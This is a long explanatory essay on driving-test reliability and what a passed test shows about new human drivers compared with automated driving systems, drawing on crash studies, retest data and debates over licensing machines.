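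In this mixture, a better candidate is four times as likely to pass as a worse one. An examiner who knew nothing else about a candidate could be 80% sure after one pass that the candidate was in the better half, and about 94% sure after two. But even the better half would average almost one serious error for every two tests. Other mixtures fit the results equally well, so these figures are only illustrative.

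Low consistency thus results partly from who takes the test. Clarke describes an earlier American study in which 373 applicants for heavy-vehicle licences drove two routes, and the correlations between their scores were only about 0.4. The researchers suggested that the applicants were too similar in skill for a test to tell them apart reliably. Groups that differ more are easier to separate. *The California Driver Performance Evaluation Project* (Hagge, 1994) describes a trial in which novices and 38 volunteers with at least five years' experience and a clean recent record took a new version of the Californian test. In the trial, 48% of the novices and 5% of the volunteers failed. A test that separates these groups well can still be a poor guide to whether a borderline novice is ready.

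The assumption of a fixed error rate is probably too simple. Jones (1978), in *The reliability of driver performance*, found only modest consistency when novices repeated a carefully designed test after two weeks. When drivers repeated it after half an hour under tightly controlled conditions, consistency was extremely high for both novices and experienced drivers. Jones suspected that the novices had learned something during the two weeks, but they may also drive better on some days than others. If their driving does vary from day to day, the result of a single 40-minute test depends partly on which day they take it.

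Jones's high figure is consistent with the model. That test scored driving at many set points, so chance had less influence than it does when one rare error decides the result. But even with many observations, candidates near the pass mark can get a different result if they retake the test. For the Swedish theory test, which has 65 multiple-choice questions, the thesis estimates that about 80% of candidates would get the same result on a second sitting. The average score was close to the pass mark, so many candidates were near it.

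### What a longer test would change

The longer people drive, the more of them make a serious error. For *A comparison of two methods of driver testing*, Fazakerley and Downing (1980) had former government driving examiners sit in on 120 advanced tests run by the Institute of Advanced Motorists. The observers marked the drives by the rules of the learner test, and their pass or fail decisions matched the Institute's in 103 cases. The share of candidates with no serious or dangerous fault fell from 83% after 30 minutes to 52% after 90 minutes.

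If every candidate had the same constant error rate, the share still without such a fault after three half-hours would be 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83, or 57%. The observed share was 52%, which suggests that errors became more frequent. If candidates had different but constant error rates, the share would be above 57%, because the error-prone ones would mostly make their first serious fault early, leaving a more careful group. The observers also recorded more serious and dangerous faults in later half-hours than in earlier ones, which tiredness, fading concentration or harder roads could explain. With 120 drivers, however, the gap between 52% and 57% is within the range of chance.

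Under the learner rule, 17% of these candidates would have failed a 30-minute test and nearly half would have failed a 90-minute one, so a pass rate means little without the length of the test.

Lengthening a test without changing the pass rule makes it stricter as well as more informative. In the two-group example above, doubling the length has the same effect as requiring two passes. The pass rate falls from 16% to under 3% in the worse half, but it also falls from 64% to 41% in the better half. If the longer test allowed one serious error, about 78% of the better half and 12% of the worse half would pass, making it more accurate for both groups than the original test. However, examiners would have to give licences to people they had just seen do something potentially dangerous.

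Baughan and Sexton suggest either lengthening the test or also counting milder errors, which are more frequent. They also suggest encouraging learners to get more experience before the test, which would move more of them out of the uncertain zone. Britain began counting milder errors towards the result in May 1999, after the retest study, when it introduced the limit on driving faults. But the limit is so high that hardly anyone fails because of it, so it can have done little for consistency.

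Hagge's Californian test was 5 to 10 minutes longer than the old one, which usually took 10 to 15 minutes. Examiners also scored manoeuvres only at places chosen in advance, although they could disqualify a driver for a dangerous error anywhere. Agreement between examiners rose from 0.69 to 0.81, and agreement between routes from 0.66 to 0.83. The standard formula predicts that the extra length alone would raise agreement between routes only to about 0.76. The fixed scoring places may explain some of the remaining rise, and so may Hagge's method, which treated two sets of manoeuvres within a single drive as the two "routes".

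### From one driving task to another

The indirect route, in which an examiner checks a few skills and assumes the rest, works only if skill in one driving task is a good guide to skill in another.

Groeger and Murphy, in *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, found little relationship between the different kinds of fault that drivers commit. Thirty licensed drivers drove a fixed route in Ireland for about half an hour while an experienced assessor recorded faults by the rules of the Irish driving test. More than half would have failed. Of 36 correlations between categories of fault, such as observation and use of the mirrors, only five were statistically significant. About two would be expected by chance, and none remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

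The same people drove in two simulators, where the tasks were more tightly controlled. How well they did a task in one simulator was related to how well they did it in the other, but performance on different tasks was mostly only weakly related. For instance, responding to a pedestrian who stepped into the road was almost unrelated to responding to a car that reversed out of a driveway, with correlations of 0.06 in one simulator and 0.16 in the other. Overall simulator performance was also unrelated to the number of faults on the road. Groeger and Murphy conclude that driving is a collection of largely separate tasks, which people learn by repeatedly meeting very similar situations.

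That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. With 30 drivers, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed weaker relationships. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far the fault categories went together, was 0.74, which implies an average correlation between categories of roughly 0.15 to 0.25. Drivers with more serious faults also tended to have more dangerous ones, with a correlation of 0.51. Drivers may well have a general tendency to drive well or badly, but one too weak to predict how they will do at a particular task.

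A relationship between two test results can be easier to detect when drivers differ more or when there is more data. The systematic review *Standardized on-road tests assessing fitness-to-drive in people with cognitive impairments* includes a test whose closed-course and open-road scores had a correlation of 0.60. Grethlein, Gonzalez and Winston (2022) sorted 33,249 virtual driving assessments of new drivers in Ohio into groups with similar skills, and these groups were associated with the drivers' later road test results.

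An experiment by the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute (VTI) suggests that a road test can miss risky driving. Seventy learners from one driving school took a screening of 16 simulated events a few days before their driving test. Failing any one event meant failing the screening, and neither the learners nor their examiners knew the results. Many of those who failed the screening because they drove too riskily then passed the driving test.

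## What happened to drivers after they passed

New drivers who did worse on their tests crash slightly more often afterwards, but researchers have needed thousands of records to detect the difference, and in some comparisons it disappears. The first thousand miles of solo driving seem to change a driver's crash rate far more than the difference between a good pass and a poor one.

### Driving faults and later crashes

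Baughan and Sexton sent a questionnaire to people who had passed the British test about seven months earlier. It asked about accidents in their first six months, how far they drove and how often they drove in the dark. For 29,559 of them, the researchers could match the answers to the examiner's record of the test.

Among men, the number of driving faults was unrelated to whether they reported an accident. Women with many faults were more likely to report an accident than women with few, but the relation was weak.

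However, people with many faults also drove less, seldom drove in the dark and were slightly older. Lower mileage can hide a difference in safety. Suppose, as an invented example, that low-fault drivers have 4 crashes per 100,000 miles and high-fault drivers have 5. If the first group drives 4,000 miles in six months and the second only 3,200, both average 0.16 crashes per driver. At equal mileage, the high-fault group would have 25% more crashes.

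Baughan and Sexton separated these influences with a statistical model:

accidents = miles^b₁ × exp(b₂/age + b₃ × night driving + b₄ × faults)

The four b's are estimated from the data. The last, b₄, measures the effect of faults among drivers of the same age who drive equally far and equally often in the dark. Each extra fault multiplies the predicted number of accidents by e^b₄, so b₄ would be zero if faults made no difference. The exponent b₁ allows accidents to rise more slowly than mileage. If b₁ is 0.5, for example, a driver who covers twice the distance has only 41% more accidents.

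In this model, accidents rose with the number of faults for both sexes, and the effect was statistically significant. High-fault drivers therefore seem to be less safe but to compensate by driving less. Baughan and Sexton see a case for failing these drivers, because nobody understands why they limit their driving and they could start driving more at any time. But Baughan and Sexton also have doubts, because these drivers do not actually have more accidents (or, among women, only slightly more), and because driving more would also give them experience, which might make them safer.

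### Why the link looks weak

The study could include only people who had passed. Those who failed and never drove alone had no later crashes to count, and those who failed before passing were included only with the test they passed. The records therefore contain no serious or dangerous faults, so the study tested only whether milder faults, which hardly ever decide a result, predict accidents.

Leaving out the weakest candidates also narrows the range of skill, which makes any relation between test scores and later crashes harder to see. Suppose the correlation was 0.30 among all candidates, and only the half with the better scores passed. If scores followed a normal distribution, the correlation among those who passed would be only about 0.19.

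Crashes also depend heavily on luck. If half of new drivers averaged 0.1 crashes in six months and the other half 0.2, about 82% of the more dangerous half would still have no crashes in that time. Even a test that put every driver in the right half would have a correlation of only about 0.13 with the number of crashes. A weak correlation with crashes therefore doesn't show whether a test is good or poor.

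### Failed attempts and hazard perception

Most people who fail the test eventually pass and drive, so counting failed attempts recovers some of the missing range in test performance. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, linked the test records of 136,643 people under 25 in Ohio to police reports of later crashes. Boufous, Ivers and colleagues (2011), in *Attempts at the practical on-road driving test and the hazard perception test*, did the same for 20,822 young drivers in New South Wales, who also had to pass a hazard perception test.

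A *hazard perception test* measures how early a candidate notices danger. The candidate watches traffic scenes filmed from a driver's seat and responds when a hazard starts to develop. In one British example, a cyclist approaches a parked car, and then a second car appears that will have to pull out round the cyclist. A good candidate responds before an emergency stop is the only option left.

In Queensland, people who fail the test may keep driving, but they face another year of restrictions, including no driving in the dark, according to *How useful is hazard perception as part of driver training*, from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV. This gives researchers an unusual chance to count the crashes of people who failed. *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?* (Horswill, Hill and Wetton, 2015) compared those drivers with drivers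 who passed, allowing for age, sex and how much each person drove.

The Department for Transport's *Cohort II*, a six-year British study, began with 42,851 learners and surveyed over 10,000 of them six months after they passed. Helman, Grayson and Parkes (2010) report the study's results for hazard perception in *How can we produce safer new drivers?*. *Driving Skills at Licensure and Time to First Crash* (2023) followed 16,914 young drivers in Ohio who had taken a simulated driving assessment when they got their licences.

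| Source | Groups compared | Difference in later crashes | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walshe and colleagues | Each extra failed road test | 8% more in the first year | 5% to 12% |
| Boufous and colleagues | Failed the road test at least four times, against passed first time | 79% more | 20% to 165% |
| Boufous and colleagues | Failed the hazard test at least twice, against passed first time | 83% more | 27% to 163% |
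| Horswill and colleagues | Failed the hazard test, against passed | 25% more in the next year | 6% to 48% |
| Helman and colleagues | Highest hazard scores, against lowest | 15.6% fewer in which the driver accepted some blame | at least 4.5% |
| *Driving Skills at Licensure* | Worst group in the simulator, against average | 11% more | 1% to 22% |

In all the results, worse test performance went with more crashes, which suggests that the tests have some predictive validity. The largest differences are between extremes, such as people who failed four times and people who passed on their first attempt. Ordinary differences between candidates predict much less. In Ohio, each extra error point on the test a driver passed was associated with about 1% more crashes in the first two months and a smaller increase over the year.

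Even a 25% difference in crash rates is little help in predicting whether any one person will crash. If 10 in 100 drivers who passed had a crash within a year, about 12 or 13 in 100 of those who failed would too. Refusing a licence to everyone who failed would bar about seven people who would not have crashed for each one who would.

Two smaller findings suggest that hazard tests measure something about how people actually drive. Hill, Horswill and colleagues (2019), in *Computer-based hazard perception test scores*, recorded everyday driving with dashboard cameras and found that test scores predicted how often people braked heavily. *VicRoads hazard perception test* reported that the test used in Victoria, Australia, had poor consistency, partly because it was short, but that its scores still helped to identify drivers who later had fatal or serious crashes.

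A new version of a test needs checking again. The Transport Research Laboratory's *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips* notes that researchers had validated the original British film clips but never the computer-generated ones based on them. The study compared learners with experienced drivers, which is an easier check than following people to see who crashes.

### The first months alone

New drivers are most likely to crash just after they start driving alone. In *Changes in collision rates among novice drivers during the first months of driving*, Mayhew, Simpson and Pak studied 40,661 drivers in Nova Scotia and found that crash rates fell most steeply in the first six months. According to Helman and colleagues, the drivers' monthly crash rate was 33% lower in the sixth month than in the first. It also fell by 27% among drivers aged 20 and over, so the drop cannot be due only to teenagers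 growing up.

The crash rate fell less steeply in Ohio, from about 15 crashes a month per 1,000 drivers in the first two months to about 11 a month over the rest of the year, calculated from figures in Walshe and colleagues. If people drive more as they gain confidence, rates per driver can understate how much they improve.

Helman and colleagues also cite a survey of 911 American high school students that measured experience in miles:

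| Miles driven since getting a licence | Crashes per 10,000 miles |
|---|---|
| First 250 | 3.2 |
| By 500 | 1.8 |
| By 750 | 1.3 |
| By 1,000 | about 0.7 |
| 1,000 to 3,500 | 0.5 to 1.0 |

At the first of these rates, there is one crash for every 12 or 13 new drivers in their first 250 miles. At the rates in the last row, there would be one crash for every 40 to 80 drivers over the same distance.

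They probably learn, among other things, to anticipate danger. In another study that Helman and colleagues describe, new drivers watched videos of developing hazards while researchers measured changes in how well their skin conducted electricity, a sign of alertness. Those who had driven more than 1,000 miles since passing responded much like drivers with at least three years' experience.

A failure rate measured on the day of the test would soon be out of date, usually because the driver had improved. This makes it a problem to infer reliability directly from the test, because doing so assumes the rate is constant. It therefore seems reasonable to expect novices to keep learning after the test, but other road users bear the extra risk while they do.

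### Licences that stay provisional

*Graduated licensing* treats a pass as provisional. At first, a new driver can drive unsupervised only in safer conditions, such as in daylight and without teenage passengers, and gets a full licence months or years later. This resembles the staged approach to automated fleets, but new drivers usually move on because time has passed, not because anyone has measured their record.

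Helman and colleagues conclude that graduated licensing reduces crashes, especially among the youngest drivers. *Learning to Drive Safely* also lists substantial evidence for it, whereas many evaluations of driver education found no safety benefit. It is less clear whether drivers remain safer once the restrictions end, because a ban on night driving prevents crashes at night without making anyone a better driver.

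After Queensland introduced a new graduated licensing system, single-vehicle crashes per novice licence fell by 11.5% a year, according to *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions*. Those that killed or seriously injured someone fell by 4.5% a year. There was no clear immediate drop. The gradual fall is consistent with successive groups of learners coming under the new rules, but other gradual changes, such as safer cars, could also have contributed.

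How safely people drive after passing a test can depend on the training they had before it, as results from Ohio show. Applicants under 18 must take 24 hours of theory and 8 hours of professional driving lessons, do 50 hours of supervised practice and hold a learner's permit for at least six months. Applicants aged 18 or over take the same test but have to do none of this. Walshe and colleagues found that in their first year, drivers licensed at 16 had 130 crashes per 1,000 drivers, while those licensed at 18 had 180. After adjustment for neighbourhood income, time with a permit and test results, the younger group's rate was still 19% lower.

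The required training may explain part of this gap, but the study had no mileage data, and younger drivers also faced restrictions after passing. Age also matters, since people licensed at 21 to 24 were exempt from the same requirements but had about as few crashes as the 16-year-olds. Even so, drivers who passed the same test had quite different crash rates, depending on their age and preparation.

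### What people can do and what they usually do

A test also differs from ordinary driving because people are on their best behaviour. In 1988, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli distinguished two kinds of job performance. *Maximum performance* is what people do when they know they are being evaluated, accept that they should do their best and need to keep it up only briefly. *Typical performance* is what they do over a long period when they are unaware of any evaluation and haven't been told to try their hardest. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance* (2013) explains that tests of typical performance assess what a person chooses to do, and so reflect motivation rather than ability.

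A driving test meets all three conditions for maximum performance. Road safety researchers make a similar distinction between *skill*, the limit of what a driver can do, and *style*, how the driver chooses to drive. Speed and following distance are mostly matters of style. Helman and colleagues cite a study in which licensed racing drivers, who presumably had excellent control of their cars, had worse safety records on ordinary roads than other drivers.

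Young drivers also drive differently once the supervisor leaves. Medical Xpress' *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver's license* (2018) describes a study led by the US National Institutes of Health. Teenagers were eight times as likely to have a crash or near miss in their first three months with a licence as in their last three months on a learner's permit. They were also four times as likely to accelerate rapidly, brake suddenly or turn hard. With a permit, they had crash and risky-driving rates similar to those of adults.

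Changes in driving style cannot explain all of this increase, because a supervising adult also points out hazards and may choose easier trips. But people who could drive gently with a parent in the car often drove less gently without one.

West and Hall (1998), in *Accident liability of novice drivers*, followed 809 learners through the test and the year after it. Hours of practice and ratings of skill predicted who would pass. Accidents seem to have depended more on the learners' general social deviance and their attitude to breaking driving rules, and an examiner has little chance of seeing either in 40 minutes.

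Motivation only partly explains crashes, though. In Cohort II, new drivers admitted to more speeding and other violations over their first three years, while their crash rate fell. Helman and colleagues point out that this suggests growing experience outweighed a worsening driving style. Even so, passing the test is better evidence of how people drive when they are trying than of how they drive with friends in the car.

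### The test as a reason to practise

Baughan and Sexton argue that the test could improve safety mainly by making learners practise, and their model of random serious errors shows how. If one such error means failure, a learner who averages four per test passes about once in 55 attempts. A learner who practises enough to average one error would need fewer than three attempts on average. A further improvement from 0.5 errors to 0.1 would save only about half an attempt. The test therefore gives very poor drivers a strong reason to practise, but that reason weakens as they approach competence, which may be why so many candidates are only just good enough to pass when they take the test.

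British learners seem to respond to this pressure. Helman and colleagues report that more than 99% of test candidates in the Cohort II study had taken lessons with a professional, although the law doesn't require any. But every major review in the two decades before 2010 found that driver education and training had little or no direct effect on new drivers' crash risk. If practice for the test has no effect either, the test can make learners work harder without making the roads safer.

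What learners practise may affect how often they crash after passing. Helman and colleagues think that traditional lessons mostly teach control of the car, which has little to do with who crashes, and that skills seldom transfer between very different situations. Learners who had driven more in busy town centres went longer before their first crash. When Britain added hazard perception to its theory test in November 2002, first-year crashes for which drivers accepted some blame fell by an estimated 17.4%, excluding those at low speed, though the true reduction could be as small as 3%. Helman and colleagues presume that learners trained for the new test.

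What learners practise can match the content of the test very closely. Helman, Vandrevala and Hutchins (2010), in *From taking direction to taking control*, gave 100 test-ready learners extra tasks that the test did not yet include. In ordinary driving under an examiner's directions, 28 would have passed. When those 28 had to find their own way by following road signs, 16 made at least one major error. The road-sign task used a different stretch of road, which may have been harder, but new drivers have to find their own way as soon as they pass.

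A later revision of the test had no measurable effect on crashes. DVSA's *The driving test trial* (2017) summarises a trial in 2015 and 2016 that compared people who passed the existing test with people who passed a new version. The two groups reported the same collision risk in their first six months, both per driver and per 1,000 miles. Learners taking the new version had prepared in much the same way, apart from practising more with a satnav. This is what one would expect if Baughan and Sexton are right. However, each instructor had trained learners for both tests, which may have blurred any difference. The summary also gives no margin of error, so a small benefit remains possible.

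*A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* describes a randomised trial in Pennsylvania that should provide better evidence on training itself. The researchers plan to assign 999 learners aged 16 and 17 to professional driving lessons, online hazard training or an unrelated safety course, then compare the groups' crashes in the first six months after they get a licence.

### A manufacturer preparing for a known test

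A company that builds automated driving systems would have at least as strong an incentive to pass the test as a learner has, since failing could delay the launch of an expensive product. But the easiest way to pass may be different for a company. A learner mostly has to learn to drive, even if some rehearse the local routes. A company could run a known route thousands of times in simulation and correct every error it found, without necessarily improving the system anywhere else. This could happen even if the software never detected that it was being tested.

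If regulators want the test to encourage general preparation, they should draw on a wide range of situations and keep the specific ones secret. The British experience with hazard perception also suggests choosing tasks with a known link to crashes. That link would be hard to establish for machines, because the studies of human drivers compared thousands of people with different results, while 10,000 cars running the same software count as one candidate. With ten different systems, a correlation between test scores and crash rates would have to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant.

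Automated drivers may also lack two things that make a weak pass less dangerous in humans. British drivers who passed with many faults tended to drive less, whereas a company whose system barely passed would have a commercial reason to put more cars on the road. New human drivers also learn from experience without anyone arranging it, while a fleet improves only if the company finds its failures and changes the software, which is then no longer the version that took the test.

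## Why a pass says more about a person than about a machine

A candidate for a driving licence must pass a test and prove that they are a person above a certain age, usually 16 in the United States and 17 in Britain. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety since the late 1990s, argues that this proof is an essential part of the evidence that a driver is reliable, and that nobody knows what should replace it for a machine.

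### What the minimum age stands for

Koopman set out the argument in *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)* (2020). Its steps are roughly these:

1. The written, vision and road tests check that a candidate knows the rules, can see and can control a car in traffic.
2. They leave out most of what can go badly wrong, such as a skid, a burst tyre or failed brakes. (Another car ran a red light during Koopman's own test, but only by chance.)
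3. A 16-year-old can usually reason about consequences, becomes more cautious when a situation is unpredictable, and finds something reasonable to do when the unexpected happens.
4. A person of that age who has the basic skills will therefore probably cope with whatever the test left out.
5. A machine that passes has the basic skills too, but nobody knows how to establish that its judgement is at least as mature as a 16-year-old's. The conclusion about everything else does not follow.

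Koopman still wants machines to at least be able to pass a driving test. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) write that licensing also relies on supervised instruction and compulsory insurance.

Other professions also license people on more than an examination. *Educational Measurement* (2026) describes credentialing as verifying everything a person needs for the job, and passing the required examinations is only part of that. According to *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a commanding officer who declares a military pilot fully qualified is trusting the pilot's decisions in abnormal conditions.

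Even when an examiner checks a skill, a pass can show less about a machine than about a person. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) gives the example of written exams, which work for people because human memory is limited and candidates have to reason about the subject. Software could memorise the answers without being able to apply them. London's taxi exam, the Knowledge, is an extreme case. It covers 25,000 streets, and CBS News' *Robotaxis coming to London pose a threat to traditional cabbies* describes a candidate who took five years to pass. A person's pass is good evidence of persistence and long familiarity with the city, but a cheap satnav can find the shortest route between two addresses without either.

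In psychology, a test has *measurement invariance* if members of different groups who have the same underlying ability get the same spread of results. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) argues that without evidence of this, nobody should read a language model's score on a human test as a measure of the human trait. It compares the mistake to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm and interpreting the number as a pulse. Driving tests are less exposed to this objection than personality questionnaires, because an examiner can judge whether a right turn was safe regardless of who or what made it. The objection does apply when the examiner uses those turns to predict what the candidate would do in an emergency.

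### Three kinds of candidate

Bayes' rule makes the argument exact. Suppose that every candidate is one of the following:

- *competent*, meaning safe both in ordinary traffic and in rare situations
- *incompetent*, meaning unsafe in ordinary traffic
- *brittle*, meaning as good as a competent driver in ordinary traffic but unsafe in rare situations, such as when a police officer waves cars through a red light

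Suppose competent and brittle candidates both pass 64% of the time and incompetent ones 16%, the pass rates in the simple mixture that fits the British retests. A pass then multiplies the odds that a candidate is competent rather than incompetent by 0.64/0.16, or 4. It doesn't change the odds that the candidate is competent rather than brittle, because both kinds pass equally often.

The starting odds here are invented. For a human candidate, let the odds of competent to incompetent to brittle be 49 : 50 : 1. For a new automated driving system that an assessor knows little about, let them be 25 : 50 : 25. After a pass they become:

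Person: 49 × 4 : 50 × 1 : 1 × 4 = 196 : 50 : 4

System: 25 × 4 : 50 × 1 : 25 × 4 = 100 : 50 : 100

| | Person, before | Person, after a pass | System, before | System, after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 49% | 78% | 25% | 40% |
| Incompetent | 50% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Brittle | 1% | 2% | 25% | 40% |

The test screens out incompetent drivers equally well whether they are human or automated. Henry Liu, a University of Michigan engineer who has proposed a driving test for machines, says that a test would keep poorly performing vehicles off the road but that no test could prevent all crashes (Fortune, 2024).

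Repeating the same test is useful only for judging the person. After five passes in a row, the chance that the person is competent is about 98%, while the chance that the system is competent is just under 50%, and further passes cannot raise it above 50%.

Something rare does occasionally happen during an ordinary test. If it happens in one test in 100, and a brittle candidate always fails when it does, each pass raises the odds of competence by about 1%. An assessor who started with even odds between competent and brittle would need about 69 passes, or 46 hours of test driving, to reach odds of 2 to 1.

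The 49 to 1 ratio for people represents what licensing authorities have learned from millions of earlier drivers, who resembled today's candidates in most relevant ways. Nobody has measured the ratio, and it must vary with age and experience. But if a quarter of all learners could handle junctions well but couldn't cope with a flood, somebody would probably have noticed by now.

### Where a machine's prior could come from

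The assessor of a new system needs other reasons to believe that it is not brittle. Koopman and Wagner suggest combining as much testing as is practical with rigorous engineering, a sound safety culture in the company and close monitoring after launch, including of near misses. They accept that considerable uncertainty will remain at launch. IDA, an American defence research institute, describes a similar approach called evidence-based licensure, in which an authority licenses a system only within limits identified in testing, and evidence of dependability builds up during development and use.

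Even a developer with enormous resources can miss rare events. Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer that has simulated 10 billion miles of driving, based on 100 million miles of recorded road data, and has checked the results with 10 million miles of real driving. A type of event that happens on average once in 100 million miles would have a 37% chance of being absent from the recorded data.

Suppose there are 100 such kinds of event. About 37 would be missing from the data, and the cars would encounter one of those 37 every 2.7 million miles on average. CBS News reports that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, drives 2 million miles a week, so it covers that distance in less than ten days. If one in 34 of these encounters killed someone, they alone would raise the system's death rate to that of American drivers in 2013.

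### The case for judging by results

Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, wants to judge self-driving cars the way examiners judge people, by how they perform in an agreed set of tests. "We don't certify drivers' brains cell by cell", she said in *When Will Autonomous Vehicles be Safe Enough?*, an interview with Martin (2018). Because these tests measure outcomes, they can stay in use when programming methods change.

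Nobody can explain exactly how a learner's brain recognises a cyclist, and licensing has never required an explanation. This is a serious objection to demanding that we understand the software first. The favourable prior for people is also based on results, namely how earlier drivers behaved on the road.

*Self-Driving Cars Should Have to Pass a Driving Test*, a 2018 Scientific American essay by a developer of autonomous shuttles, compares certifying self-driving cars to approving medicines, which regulators can show to be safe and effective without knowing how they work. The essay proposes putting human test drivers and self-driving software through the same scenarios over many trials, and certifying any car that does at least as well as the people. The scenarios would include roadworks, wrong-way drivers and police officers whose directions contradict the traffic lights. Software updates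 could go through the same process.

A test made up of rare scenarios would be much better than an ordinary one at detecting brittle systems. Suppose it has ten scenarios, and a competent system handles each one 99% of the time and a brittle system 80%. The competent system would pass all ten about 90% of the time and the brittle one about 11%, so passing all ten would multiply the odds that a system is competent by more than 8.

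Passing ten test scenarios is evidence of reliability only if those ten are a fair guide to all the others. A developer may have trained an automated system on those ten or very similar ones, and the system could then fail at an eleventh. A person and a machine with identical scores could still perform differently outside the test. Someone who understands a police officer's hand signals will probably also understand a passer-by frantically waving at them to stop, but we expect this because of what we know about people, and it may not hold for a machine.

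The comparison with medicines has a similar limit. A trial in which none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect rules out only rates above about one in 1,000. Those patients are at least a sample of the people who will take the drug, while a list of scenarios is not a sample of anything unless somebody knows how often each one occurs. Koopman prefers a comparison with aircraft, whose makers engineer them to be safe and use testing to check that the engineering worked.

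Cummings and Koopman disagree less than the remark about brain cells suggests. Cummings wants early driverless cars to face a much stricter vision test than people do, and would relax it only as the technology improved. In 2018 she also said that driverless cars lacked human drivers' flexibility in dangerous situations, according to Duke Today's *Technological, Regulatory Innovation Needed to Ensure Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Research* (2018).

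Cummings's own tests also take many runs. In Physics Today's *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer* (2026), she describes sending cars with driver-assistance systems towards an inflatable pedestrian at 40 miles an hour, a couple of hundred times. One system on the market could not reliably detect it. Even 200 successes in a row would rule out only failure rates above about 1.5%, and only for that dummy on that track. Judging by results is defensible, but it gives little support to a 40-minute test.

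Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026), in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, argue that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists. They may well be right, and that is also a reason for caution. The National's *Are driverless cars the answer to London's chaotic roads?* (2026) reports that the head of Britain's Road Safety Foundation came out of a 24-minute ride in a Waymo taxi convinced that the technology could make roads safer. Whatever the merits of that conclusion, so short a ride can have added very little evidence for it. Passengers who see a car handle junctions smoothly may assume it has all the other abilities they would expect of a person who drove like that.

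Companies can use a pass as publicity. In April 2024, Hyundai released a campaign film of its robotaxi passing a simulated American licence test (Wood, 2024, *Hyundai Ioniq 5 robotaxi passes US driving test*). The car made no mistakes, according to InsideEVs' *Hyundai Ioniq 5 Robotaxi Passes Simulated Driving Test In Las Vegas*, but it drove on a closed course.

### Graduated licences for machines

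Sivak and Schoettle (2015), in *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, support licensing tests, partly because manufacturers' systems differ from one another just as people do. They also noticed the gap that concerns Koopman. No American state tests whether drivers can recognise visual patterns, presumably because all people are good at it. Computers at the time were not, and one of the paper's two examples was a flooded road. A flooded road also led to the recall of 3,791 Waymo vehicles in 2026, according to *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (Fox Business, 2026).

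However, they reject graduated licensing for machines. A teenager who drives by day gets better at handling the car and so becomes readier to drive at night, but no amount of daytime driving will give a machine the sensors it needs in poor light. In their view, a system either has the hardware and software for a situation or it doesn't. They would allow a restricted licence if the manufacturer chose to exclude conditions such as darkness and snow. To get a full licence, the vehicle would have to be updated and then pass a further test.

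Sivak and Schoettle are right that a machine does not learn night driving by practising in daylight. But they treat a capability as something a machine either has or lacks, when a system might detect 99% of pedestrians in the dark and miss the rest. Developers can also use recorded miles to train the next version.

More importantly, a restricted period gives the authority time to observe the driver, whether or not the driver learns anything. Daytime driving could reveal a fault in how the software reacts to pedestrians it has already detected, and that fault would matter just as much at night. Cummings means something closer to this when she compares her own proposal to graduated licensing, since she is talking about the trust people gain in a system by watching it operate.

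### Perception and common sense

Koopman's argument relies on several assumed differences between people and machines, and it sometimes overrates people. The most obvious difference is that people share common sense. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a pilot, who would notice if a wing came off even though no rule requires pilots to check for this. The designers of an automated pilot would have to provide for it explicitly.

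A new driver knows from common sense what a child is and that hitting one would be terrible. Common sense is less help in predicting which parked car is about to pull out, a skill new drivers seem to learn mostly after the test. Groeger and Murphy's results also suggested that skill in one driving task may be a poor guide to skill in another. Step 4 of Koopman's argument is therefore doubtful even for people, at least in their first few months after passing.

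Some developers think machines can acquire something similar. Alex Kendall, who runs the British company Wayve, told Fortune (2026) that a self-driving car cannot rely on instructions for every scenario, and that Wayve's system instead learns how the world works from millions of hours of driving data. The gap will narrow if that learning carries over to strange situations as well as a person's does, but the way a company trains its software does not establish that this has happened.

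### Knowing one's limits

Koopman considers people moderately good at noticing when they don't understand what is going on, and machine learning notoriously bad at it. He cites no measurements for either claim. The British drivers who passed with many faults and then drove less may have known their limits, but that is only a guess.

People are poor at staying alert. Cummings measured people's brain activity during four hours in a driving simulator and found that it dropped, on average, after about 20 minutes. A British driving test lasts about twice that long, but most candidates are probably nervous enough to stay alert to the end.

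A developer can program a machine with some explicit limits, such as never setting off in snow, but making it detect a situation that its designers never thought of is much harder. Streetsblog USA's opinion article *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) proposes that the safety test require manufacturers to demonstrate what a vehicle does when its confidence drops, and what a remote helper may then authorise. This is a good idea, but an assessor can stage only situations that somebody has thought of. A car could also pass by stopping whenever it was unsure, which is not always safe or helpful. During a power cut in San Francisco, for example, Waymo's cars stopped and blocked the streets.

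### Self-preservation

Drivers who crash may be hurt, so examiners can assume that candidates have a reason to be careful. The Scientific American essay accepts that nobody can assume this of a machine and says tests for machines should therefore be more rigorous.

The wish to stay alive does not stop people from driving drunk or too fast, and it protects pedestrians less than it protects the driver. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists traits, such as aggression and impulsiveness, that matter when certifying people but should not need to be considered for software.

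In one respect, a pass may be better evidence about a machine than about a person. Software has no motive to drive worse once the examiner has left, so its typical performance should be closer to its maximum. Human error is still possible, as Cummings points out, because people write the software.

### Changes after the test

People change gradually after they pass, at first mostly for the better, but an update can suddenly change how a machine drives. In one recall report, NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, lists Waymo software from the release of 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November, 11 weeks later. A pass from the beginning of that August would have been for earlier software.

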